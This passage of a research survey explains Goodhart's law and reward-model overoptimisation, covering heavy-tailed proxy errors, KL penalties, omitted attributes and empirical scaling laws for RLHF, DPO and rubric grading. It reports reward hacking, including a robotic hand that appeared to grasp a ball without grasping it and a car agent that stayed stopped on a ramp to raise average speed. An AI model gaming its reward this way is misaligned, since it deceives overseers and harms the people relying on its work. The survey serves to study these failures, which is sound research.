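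The theorem requires V and X to be independent and the average of V to be finite. It also requires X to be "subexponential", which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: when two independent errors add up to a very large number, it is almost always because one of them is very large by itself. Finally, the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. Under these conditions,

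E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

which means that extremely strong selection is no better than choosing at random. Mild selection still helps, so the true value rises and then falls back to where it started.

A companion theorem shows that if the error's tail is lighter than an exponential, as with bell-curve or bounded errors, and V has no upper limit, then V's average grows without limit as t rises, whatever the shape of V's tail. When both tails are heavy and V's is sufficiently heavier, extreme scores come from extreme values of V and the error hardly matters.

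El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached similar conclusions by studying the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top scorers. They define the weak law as this correlation falling to zero, and the strong law as it turning negative. Their clearest example of the weak form has a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error. The exponential distribution is the borderline case, in which a good option's advantage over a bad one stays constant once the threshold exceeds 1. The average goal therefore levels off. If the errors average 0.1, it levels off at 0.90, and stronger selection raises only the score.

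They found the strong form when the error followed a power law, which has a heavy tail. The following figures are for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5, for any x above 0.1.

| Proxy score required | Share of options kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 11% | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.64 |
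| 10 | 1 in 88,000 | 0.52 |

Across all options, this proxy has a correlation of 0.89 with the true value, which most people would consider very good. Keeping the top tenth or so gives excellent results, but keeping only the very highest scorers loses nearly all of the benefit. The correlation turns negative among top scorers because an option with a lower true value needs a larger error to reach the cutoff, and when errors follow a power law, options that need larger errors tend to overshoot the cutoff by more.

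El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective to be when errors follow a power law. If the overall correlation is ρ, keeping a smaller share than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, that share is the top 14%. The rule seems too cautious in the example above, where it sets the limit at the top 52%, although the true value keeps improving until only about the top 11% is kept.

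The damage can also come much later than the rule suggests. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave the goal a power-law tail, but one thinner than the error's, the strong effect appeared only when selecting about one in four million. Their numerical results for a log-normal error, which is also heavy-tailed, suggest a rise, a fall and then a second rise to a higher level than before. They haven't proved this and warn that the computation may be unreliable, but it is a reason not to assume that every heavy tail produces the same curve.

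### Why a KL penalty does not rescue a heavy-tailed proxy

Developers often train language models with the KL penalty used in Gans's model, hoping to keep the system close to its original behaviour, where the reward model's errors are small. That hope fails when the errors are heavy-tailed because, as Kwa and colleagues proved, some policies then gain a huge average reward while diverging very little from the original system, as measured by KL.

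They construct such a policy by taking all the outputs that score above some very high level t and raising their combined probability to a constant divided by t. Suppose an output scores above t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If the new policy produces them once in a hundred outputs, the average score rises by about 15, while the policy diverges from the base by only 0.15 nats. Using scores above 100,000 instead, and producing them once in 10,000 outputs, gives the same rise with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. With bell-curve scores of the same variance, raising the average by 15 requires a divergence of at least 150 nats.

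In the second policy, 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are what the base policy would have produced. If true value has a light tail, such a small change in behaviour can hardly affect average true value. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic", by which they mean no better than the base policy.

The theorem proves only that these policies exist, so training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, both the reward and the divergence will keep growing, which could allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about what happens when developers cap the divergence at a fixed level. Once the average reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, which adds little divergence, than by improving its ordinary answers.

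If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. The small model's scores on random strings looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous.

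Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used an automated attack to search for token strings with very high rewards. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

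This is good evidence that heavy tails were not a practical problem for those two models. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because a better search might find higher scores, and the experiment measured the tail of the whole score instead of the tail of the error. Gao and colleagues had found that optimising against reward models made the true objective worse, which light-tailed, independent errors cannot do. The OpenAI reward models in that study may have had heavier tails than the open ones, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors were not independent of the true value.

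### When bad options get the big errors

If errors are independent of true value, a better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. Selection may therefore bring no improvement, but as Thomas and Kwa point out, it can never do worse on average than choosing at random. It can do worse only if the errors tend to overrate bad options relative to good ones.

Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. An agent that picks an action at random gets −5 on average. If it looks at two random actions and takes the one with the higher estimate, it averages about −3. If it takes the highest estimate of all ten, it picks a bad action 90% of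 the time and averages about −17, because one of the five noisier estimates is usually the highest.

The Bayesian remedy works here if the agent knows how noisy each estimate is. The agent should move only about 2% of the way from the overall average of −5 towards a noisy estimate, but 98% of the way towards a precise one. A bad action would then need an estimate of around 770 to be chosen, which almost never happens. Arbital warns that an agent could also be wrong about the noise or about its prior belief, and that a wide enough search would find the options where those mistakes matter most.

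El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the harm can be unlimited. In their construction, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, so checking both would reveal no problem. The error differs only in its tail, which is slightly heavier for worse options. As selection gets stronger, the selected options increasingly come from those with the heaviest tail, and their average true value falls towards minus infinity.

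They also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm that suggests items over 100 rounds to a user whose taste gradually shifts towards what the user has already seen. The proxy predicts the user's satisfaction but badly underestimates how strongly past recommendations change the user's taste. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, less than 2% of the best available. The simulation shows how a plausible mistake, underestimating the system's effect on its users, can produce large errors where the proxy score is highest. They chose the numbers for illustration, so it doesn't show that real recommenders fail in the same way.

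In a review appended to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy praised Thomas and Kwa's use of real mathematics. Her main objection was that their model implausibly assumes a proxy's error is independent of the true value. She argued that the failures that worry people occur when a proxy that works in ordinary circumstances breaks down elsewhere, as in extremal Goodhart, and she did not expect such errors to behave like random noise. For example, an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but the expert's opinion no longer reflects the proposal's quality if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

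Thomas and Kwa had already listed independence between true value and error among the assumptions that fail in practice. Ambitious plans tend to have larger consequences and to be harder to evaluate, so their true values and their errors both vary more. Dependence can also help, because some excellent work, such as a mathematical proof written in a formal language, is unusually easy to check. Their theorems are most useful for showing that a heavy tail is enough to cancel the benefit of strong selection, even when the errors don't tend to favour bad options. They don't show that a light-tailed proxy is safe.

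Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to that conclusion. In it, the true value V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 get bell-curve errors with a variance of 4, and the proxy scores all other options perfectly. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero. But extreme scores come almost entirely from the options between −1 and 1, so strong selection cannot raise the average true value above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection still favours the better options within that range.) If all options had been equally noisy, the average true value would have risen without limit. Removing the errors from the best options made strong selection less useful, because those errors had helped the best options get the highest scores.

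Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependence more systematically. For a true value and an error that jointly follow a bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c, they found that the average true value above a high threshold m is approximately

E[V | U > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If good options tend to get negative errors, each extra point of proxy score can bring more than a point of true value. If bad options get much larger errors, the covariance between the proxy and the true value, a + c, can be negative, and then selection does harm. Such a proxy would be misleading even under weak selection. As long as the true value and the errors jointly follow a bell curve, a proxy that helps under weak selection also helps under strong selection. The problem in Arbital's example comes from mixing two groups of options with different amounts of noise, which no single joint bell curve can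 describe.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. The goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and strong optimisation drives it towards 0. They report, surprisingly, that a lighter-tailed error makes this worse. Among options scoring above 100, the goal averages about 0.0001 with the heavier-tailed error and 0.000001 with the lighter-tailed one.

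That comparison holds the proxy score fixed, but a score of 100 is a hundred times rarer with the lighter tail. If the optimiser instead keeps the top millionth of options, the average goal value is about one millionth in both versions. At equal selection strength, the tail makes almost no difference in this example, and the harm comes from the link between large errors and low goal values.

### Leaving out something valuable

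The models so far take the errors as given. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) suggests why high scores and bad outcomes might go together. In its model, people care about several attributes, the proxy measures only some of them, and all of them compete for the same limited resources. An optimiser can then raise the proxy by taking resources away from the attributes the proxy leaves out.

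One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, maximising it gives about 7.1 for each of those and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being. In their simulation, the true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The true value ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

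The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller case that is easy to follow by hand. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and neither can go below zero. The resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the one before. Suppose the world starts at x = 3, y = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, and the optimiser uses up the spare resources before it cuts y.

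| x (proxy) | y (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the optimiser improves x without reducing y. Then it trades one unit of y for 0.42 of x, a second for 0.17, and the last for 0.08. Each trade raises the proxy. The true value is still at or above its starting level after 80% of the proxy's rise, and nearly all of the damage happens in the last 20%.

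Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an optimiser settles at a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and raise the score. The proof assumes that increasing any attribute always uses resources and that increasing any attribute the proxy counts always raises the score.

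Driving the omitted attributes to their minimum can be disastrous, and a further theorem gives conditions under which it will be. For any chosen level of true value, however low, the states that reach it within the resource limit must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or brings the true value below that level. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to ensure this. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The true value then eventually drops below the chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy counts and however the optimiser works. If y in the small case could fall to −10, for example, the optimiser would lower it that far to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and the true value would be about −5.7.

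Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining this kind of failure. It can hold even when optimisation leaves people better off than they were. In the small case, a world that starts at x = 2, y = 2 has a true value of 4, which rises to 6 and then falls to 4.25. This is a reversal, but the final result is still better than doing nothing. Compactness also does not hold when there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though maximising a proxy can still do harm.

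He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then end in a loss. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition because no achievable state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not. Whether an incomplete proxy does harm therefore depends partly on how good the starting state is, since there is more to lose when the omitted attributes are already at good levels.

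The result depends on x and y competing for resources. If they had separate budgets, maximising x would leave y unchanged, and omitting y from the proxy would only mean missing a chance to improve it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly note that if the optimiser cannot affect the omitted attributes, all of a suitable proxy's gains are real. Many valuable things also support one another. A recommender that shows its users almost identical videos may bore them and lose advertising revenue, in which case maximising revenue would protect some diversity. Their model rules out such mutual support by making every improvement use up shared resources. It also has no timescale, so the theorems guarantee an eventual loss without showing whether a real system would ever optimise hard enough to reach it.

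In Neth's example, the error X in U = V + X is −y, so the less y a state contains, the more the proxy overrates it. The highest-scoring state also has the largest error. This is the kind of dependence Kosoy had in mind, and it arises without noise or a heavy tail.

### Assumptions and predicted results

| Assumptions | Effect of stronger optimisation on the true value | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
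| Independent bell-curve value and error | Keeps rising, by a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise | Shortfall | Smith and Winkler describe the disappointment |
| Jointly bell-curve value and error, with a proxy that helps at the start | Keeps rising | Usually a shortfall | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Bounded value, independent exponential error | Rises, then levels off | Plateau | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
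| Independent heavy-tailed error, value with a sufficiently lighter tail | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Reversal, but no worse than random | *When is Goodhart catastrophic* |
| Heavy-tailed error, light-tailed value, KL divergence close to zero | Can stay near the base policy's level while the proxy rises without limit | Plateau | Kwa and colleagues |
| Error with a heavier tail for worse options | Can fall without limit | Reversal below the starting point | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
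| Omitted attributes that compete for shared resources, under Actual Balance | Ends below its starting level | Reversal below the starting point | Neth, building on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell |

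## What happens when a learned reward is optimised harder?

The theorems allow almost any outcome, depending on which errors a proxy makes, and nobody can identify those errors in advance by inspecting a reward model. Researchers have therefore measured the effect by optimising a language model harder and harder against one unchanged reward model, then having a better judge score the answers.

In the earliest of these experiments, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised policies to varying degrees against one reward model and paid labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Under best-of-n, quality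 peaked sooner and at a much lower level when the target was ROUGE, an older automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference, than when it was a reward model.

### A model in place of the labellers

Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human judgements at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (6B), which OpenAI had trained earlier on human preferences. They treated its score, called the gold reward, as the true objective.

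The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n in one set of runs and reinforcement learning in another, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

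One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it selected a sentence about the swirling debris of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold reward fell to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, it selected an answer about potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55, the highest of all. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

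### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For small changes KL behaves like a squared distance, so d behaves like a distance. The average gain in gold reward, R, followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives these results.

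| KL (nats) | d | Candidates needed | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, here a KL of 4, and falls to zero at twice that d, a KL of 16. Six candidates give three quarters of the maximum gain, and 22,000 candidates give no more than that.

The best-of-n formula is unusually well supported for a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The row for 16 nats is beyond the range they tested. Taken literally, the formula also implies that the gold reward eventually falls without limit, but a fit up to 10 nats can't establish that.

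The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. Its gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The formula can't be right for very small changes, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried extrapolated less well. During training, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-n did.

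Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to the kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart, in which optimisation selects answers that the proxy happens to overrate. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. This interpretation is plausible, but a fitted curve can't by itself identify the cause of the decline.

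### What delays the peak

Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In the best-of-n example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 would move the peak from 4 nats to 6.25 nats and raise the maximum gain from 1 to 1.25.

More training data also improved the gold reward and delayed the damage, but the pattern was less regular, and Gao and colleagues offered no formula for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did.

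Rubric-based rewards, a newer kind of learned reward, show the same dependence on the quality of the proxy. Each question comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and a language model grader decides which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B model on medical questions with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both runs with a panel of three frontier models applying the same rubrics.

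Under the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. Among the criteria that the weak grader newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger grader, the benchmark score was still rising when training ended, and the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%.

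Choosing the proxy that is most accurate on a test set can lead to a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using smaller language models as judges and a fixed 32B judge as the gold model. Some of the smaller judges reasoned in writing before choosing the better story, while others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that answered at once produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

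In the most striking case, training raised a 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. A policy optimised against the trained judge climbed to a gold rating of 803, on a scale like that of chess ratings, and then fell to 501. A policy optimised against the untrained judge never climbed as high but finished at 542. The more accurate judge therefore produced a better policy under moderate optimisation but a worse one by the end. Accuracy on human-written stories doesn't measure accuracy on stories written by a heavily optimised policy. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the experiment doesn't show that written reasoning caused the difference.

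In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the usual KL penalty. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, so it worked like stopping the training early. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

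Developers can also collect fresh judgements during training and build a new reward model, although the objective then no longer stays fixed. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of

β d log k

Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. Wang and colleagues likewise report that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but that the gains diminish.

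### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on the human comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. These methods have no reward model to exploit, so one might hope that they avoid the problem.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation persists in these algorithms. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. As KL divergence from the starting model increased, the quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With the loosest limits on KL, the models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the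 data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so the results don't establish the logarithmic form.

They attribute this to the finite set of comparisons, which leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C. One labeller preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody saw C. DPO's training loss depends only on the relative probability of A and B. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves the lowest possible loss, but so does one that nearly always gives C and otherwise gives A and B equally often. In a small simulation with only one recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

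### Do larger policies overoptimise sooner?

Two studies found that policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's flaws faster. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. Mahmoud and colleagues tested policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the weak medical grader, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every size.

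The other two experiments gave conflicting results on whether larger policies overoptimise more. Rafailov and colleagues found that the 1B model deteriorated almost immediately and the 6.9B model was the least prone to overoptimisation. Raychev and colleagues found that the effect of size depended on the judge. With a reasoning judge, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 steps, compared with 320 for the 4B policy. These figures are in training steps rather than KL, so the 8B policy may have peaked earlier partly because it changed more with each step. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies did better. For policies of this size, a rule that larger models overoptimise more would be wrong about as often as right.

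### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues left the effect of data without a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If developers have M comparisons and let the policy move at most K nats from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The derivation starts from a simplified picture. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. The base policy chooses among relevant answers without regard to reward. The optimised policy may use the M comparisons in any way at all, as long as it stays within K nats of the base policy on average. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain is at most

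σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two separate limits.

The limit from K would apply even to a policy with perfect knowledge of the rewards. For any positive number t, a standard inequality from information theory says that t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the base policy's average of exp(t × (reward − mean)). For a bell curve that logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

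gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

and the value of t that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into σ√(2K). High rewards get rarer so quickly under a bell curve that doubling the gain takes four times the KL.

The limit set by the number of comparisons, M, would apply even with no limit on KL. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives no average gain. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and here m is about 2pM.

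To show that the bound is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. The policy then gives the highest-ranked relevant answer or, if K is small, the best of a small random group. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this policy comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when K and M are large. The method also works with unreliable labels if there are enough of them.

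The maximum gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If half of all answers are relevant to a prompt, 600 comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations and 300,000 can support at most 5.0, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum by 40%.

The same reasoning suggests an optimisation budget K of about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data unused, and the data contain no further information to guide a larger one. Each doubling of the data then justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra optimisation, though in best-of-n that is enough to roughly double the number of candidates.

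### Testing the new law

A 70B reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. Aouad and colleagues used up to 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each, or at most 300,000 in all. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n.

With noiseless labels, a multiple of √log M plus a constant explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √M explained 80%, and one based on M explained 57%. These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to the amount of data or its square root. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 99.2% for √log M. When Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, the fit dropped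 to about 95% or 96%, and log M fit slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy.

The datasets also differed in how many prompts they covered. The smallest had 600 comparisons from two prompts and the largest drew on 1,000 prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing more kinds of question. The gold rewards also didn't follow a bell curve exactly. In the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side.

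### A ceiling is different from a reversal

The new law describes the best result developers can get by choosing the right optimisation strength, but not what happens if they optimise beyond that point. The experiment uses only each proxy's peak gold reward, so a later fall can't affect the fit.

The theory doesn't predict a fall either. Its proof of what is achievable uses an ideal proxy, which scores every answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. An answer that appears in no comparison gets the average score. With this proxy, any increase in the expected proxy score is an equal increase in the expected gold reward, so relaxing the limit on KL can never do harm on average. The gain rises until the policy has used all the information in the data, then plateaus. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction protects against the optimiser's curse in the same way.

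A reversal requires a proxy that gives some answers high scores without good evidence. Trained networks do this, as the tornado answer illustrates, and Gao and colleagues measured the resulting decline. So optimising far beyond log(pM) would be useless with an ideal proxy but can be harmful with a real one. It is hard to say how far beyond, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody has measured for a real dataset.

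### What a gold model can reveal about human preferences

A gold model lets experimenters easily score millions of answers and, because it generated the labels, measure the proxy's error exactly. This error is only the difference between the proxy and another model. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model that copied those human judgements would give this a high score.

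A gold model can also agree with people on individual answers and still be misleading about overoptimisation. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the same training and selection methods using three sources of preferences: paid crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a mixed pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of their training labels flipped at random. With both the crowdworkers and the mixed pool, quality rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% compared with 66%), but it showed no fall in quality, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that much stronger optimisation was safe.

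Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, with more errors that optimisation can exploit. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled every pair consistently and the gold reward still fell. Their proxy reward models were smaller than the gold model, which may have been enough to cause errors.

If a gold model misses the same flaws as the proxy, it will underestimate the damage. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but that is weak evidence of its reliability on machine-written ones. In one highly rated run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. A different, larger model compared the best stories produced by training with each of the two kinds of judge. It chose those from the quick-answering judges in 42 of 80 cases,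 which is too close to an even split to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for shared blind spots by having some judges assess answers without the rubric. After training with the strong grader, judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those who assessed overall quality without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The better grader reduced errors in applying the rubric but couldn't correct for what the rubric left out. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so this too is indirect evidence about people.

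Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings directly. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and shifted the weight gradually towards items with high proxy scores. For a small KL of K, they prove that the average human rating rises by approximately

A√K + BK

This has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. The coefficient A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human rating, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. For a perfect proxy, A√K equals σ√(2K), the upper limit on the gain in Aouad and colleagues' theorem. B corrects for how the ratings behave among items with unusual proxy scores. Estimating both coefficients on 30% of the items predicted the gains on the rest better than estimating A alone.

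The formula covers only very gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 normally reaches 0.19. A negative B means the gains are starting to level off, but it doesn't predict a later fall. To observe a fall, researchers have to ask people to judge the heavily optimised answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

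## Is the turn gradual or sudden, and can it be seen coming?

The curves that Gao and colleagues measured bend gently. If every proxy behaved that way, a developer could measure the true objective under weak optimisation, fit a curve and stop optimising before the predicted peak.

Even then, the measurements would have to be very precise. On the illustrative best-of-n curve from the previous section, the gain is 0.44 at 0.25 nats and 0.75 at 1 nat, and the peak comes at 4 nats. Those two points are enough to determine the whole curve. But if the first measurement is 0.02 too high and the second 0.02 too low, the predicted peak moves to 2.2 nats, and if the errors are reversed, it moves to 12. In some experiments, the true objective didn't follow a gentle curve.

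### The car that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each setting and nine flawed proxies in all. Some proxies gave a relevant factor the wrong weight, for example by penalising acceleration, and therefore emissions, too lightly. Others used a similar measure in place of the true one, such as average speed instead of average commute time, and others covered only part of the system.

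Pan and colleagues held each proxy fixed and made the agents more capable in four ways: larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions and less noisy observations. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. For four of those five, it fell abruptly, at what they call a phase transition.

In one case the agent controls a car joining a busy highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. This scores well because the other cars don't have to slow down. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway, travelling at 30 metres per second. If the agent's car merges, all 20 slow to 25. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 28.5, counting the stopped car. The true reward was based on commute time, which keeps growing for the car on the ramp.

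Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally. Merging and stopping are separate strategies, so no intermediate behaviour would have warned of the change. The two strategies can score almost the same on the proxy and very differently on the true reward, much as Garrabrant's targets of 0.499 and 0.501 send the winner to opposite ends of the range. An agent that always uses the strategy with the best proxy score it has found switches completely as soon as it finds one that scores slightly higher.

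Best-of-n and KL-penalised training change behaviour more gradually because they mix strategies. In Gans's example of the three answers, the bad answer's share grows from 10% to 90% as the KL penalty falls by a factor of more than five. Developers who increase optimisation pressure in small steps would see the change coming if they can recognise a bad answer.

Pan and colleagues designed these proxies to be flawed, so the count of five in nine doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. Some of the abruptness could also come from testing only a few network sizes, since any change between two tested sizes looks like a jump.

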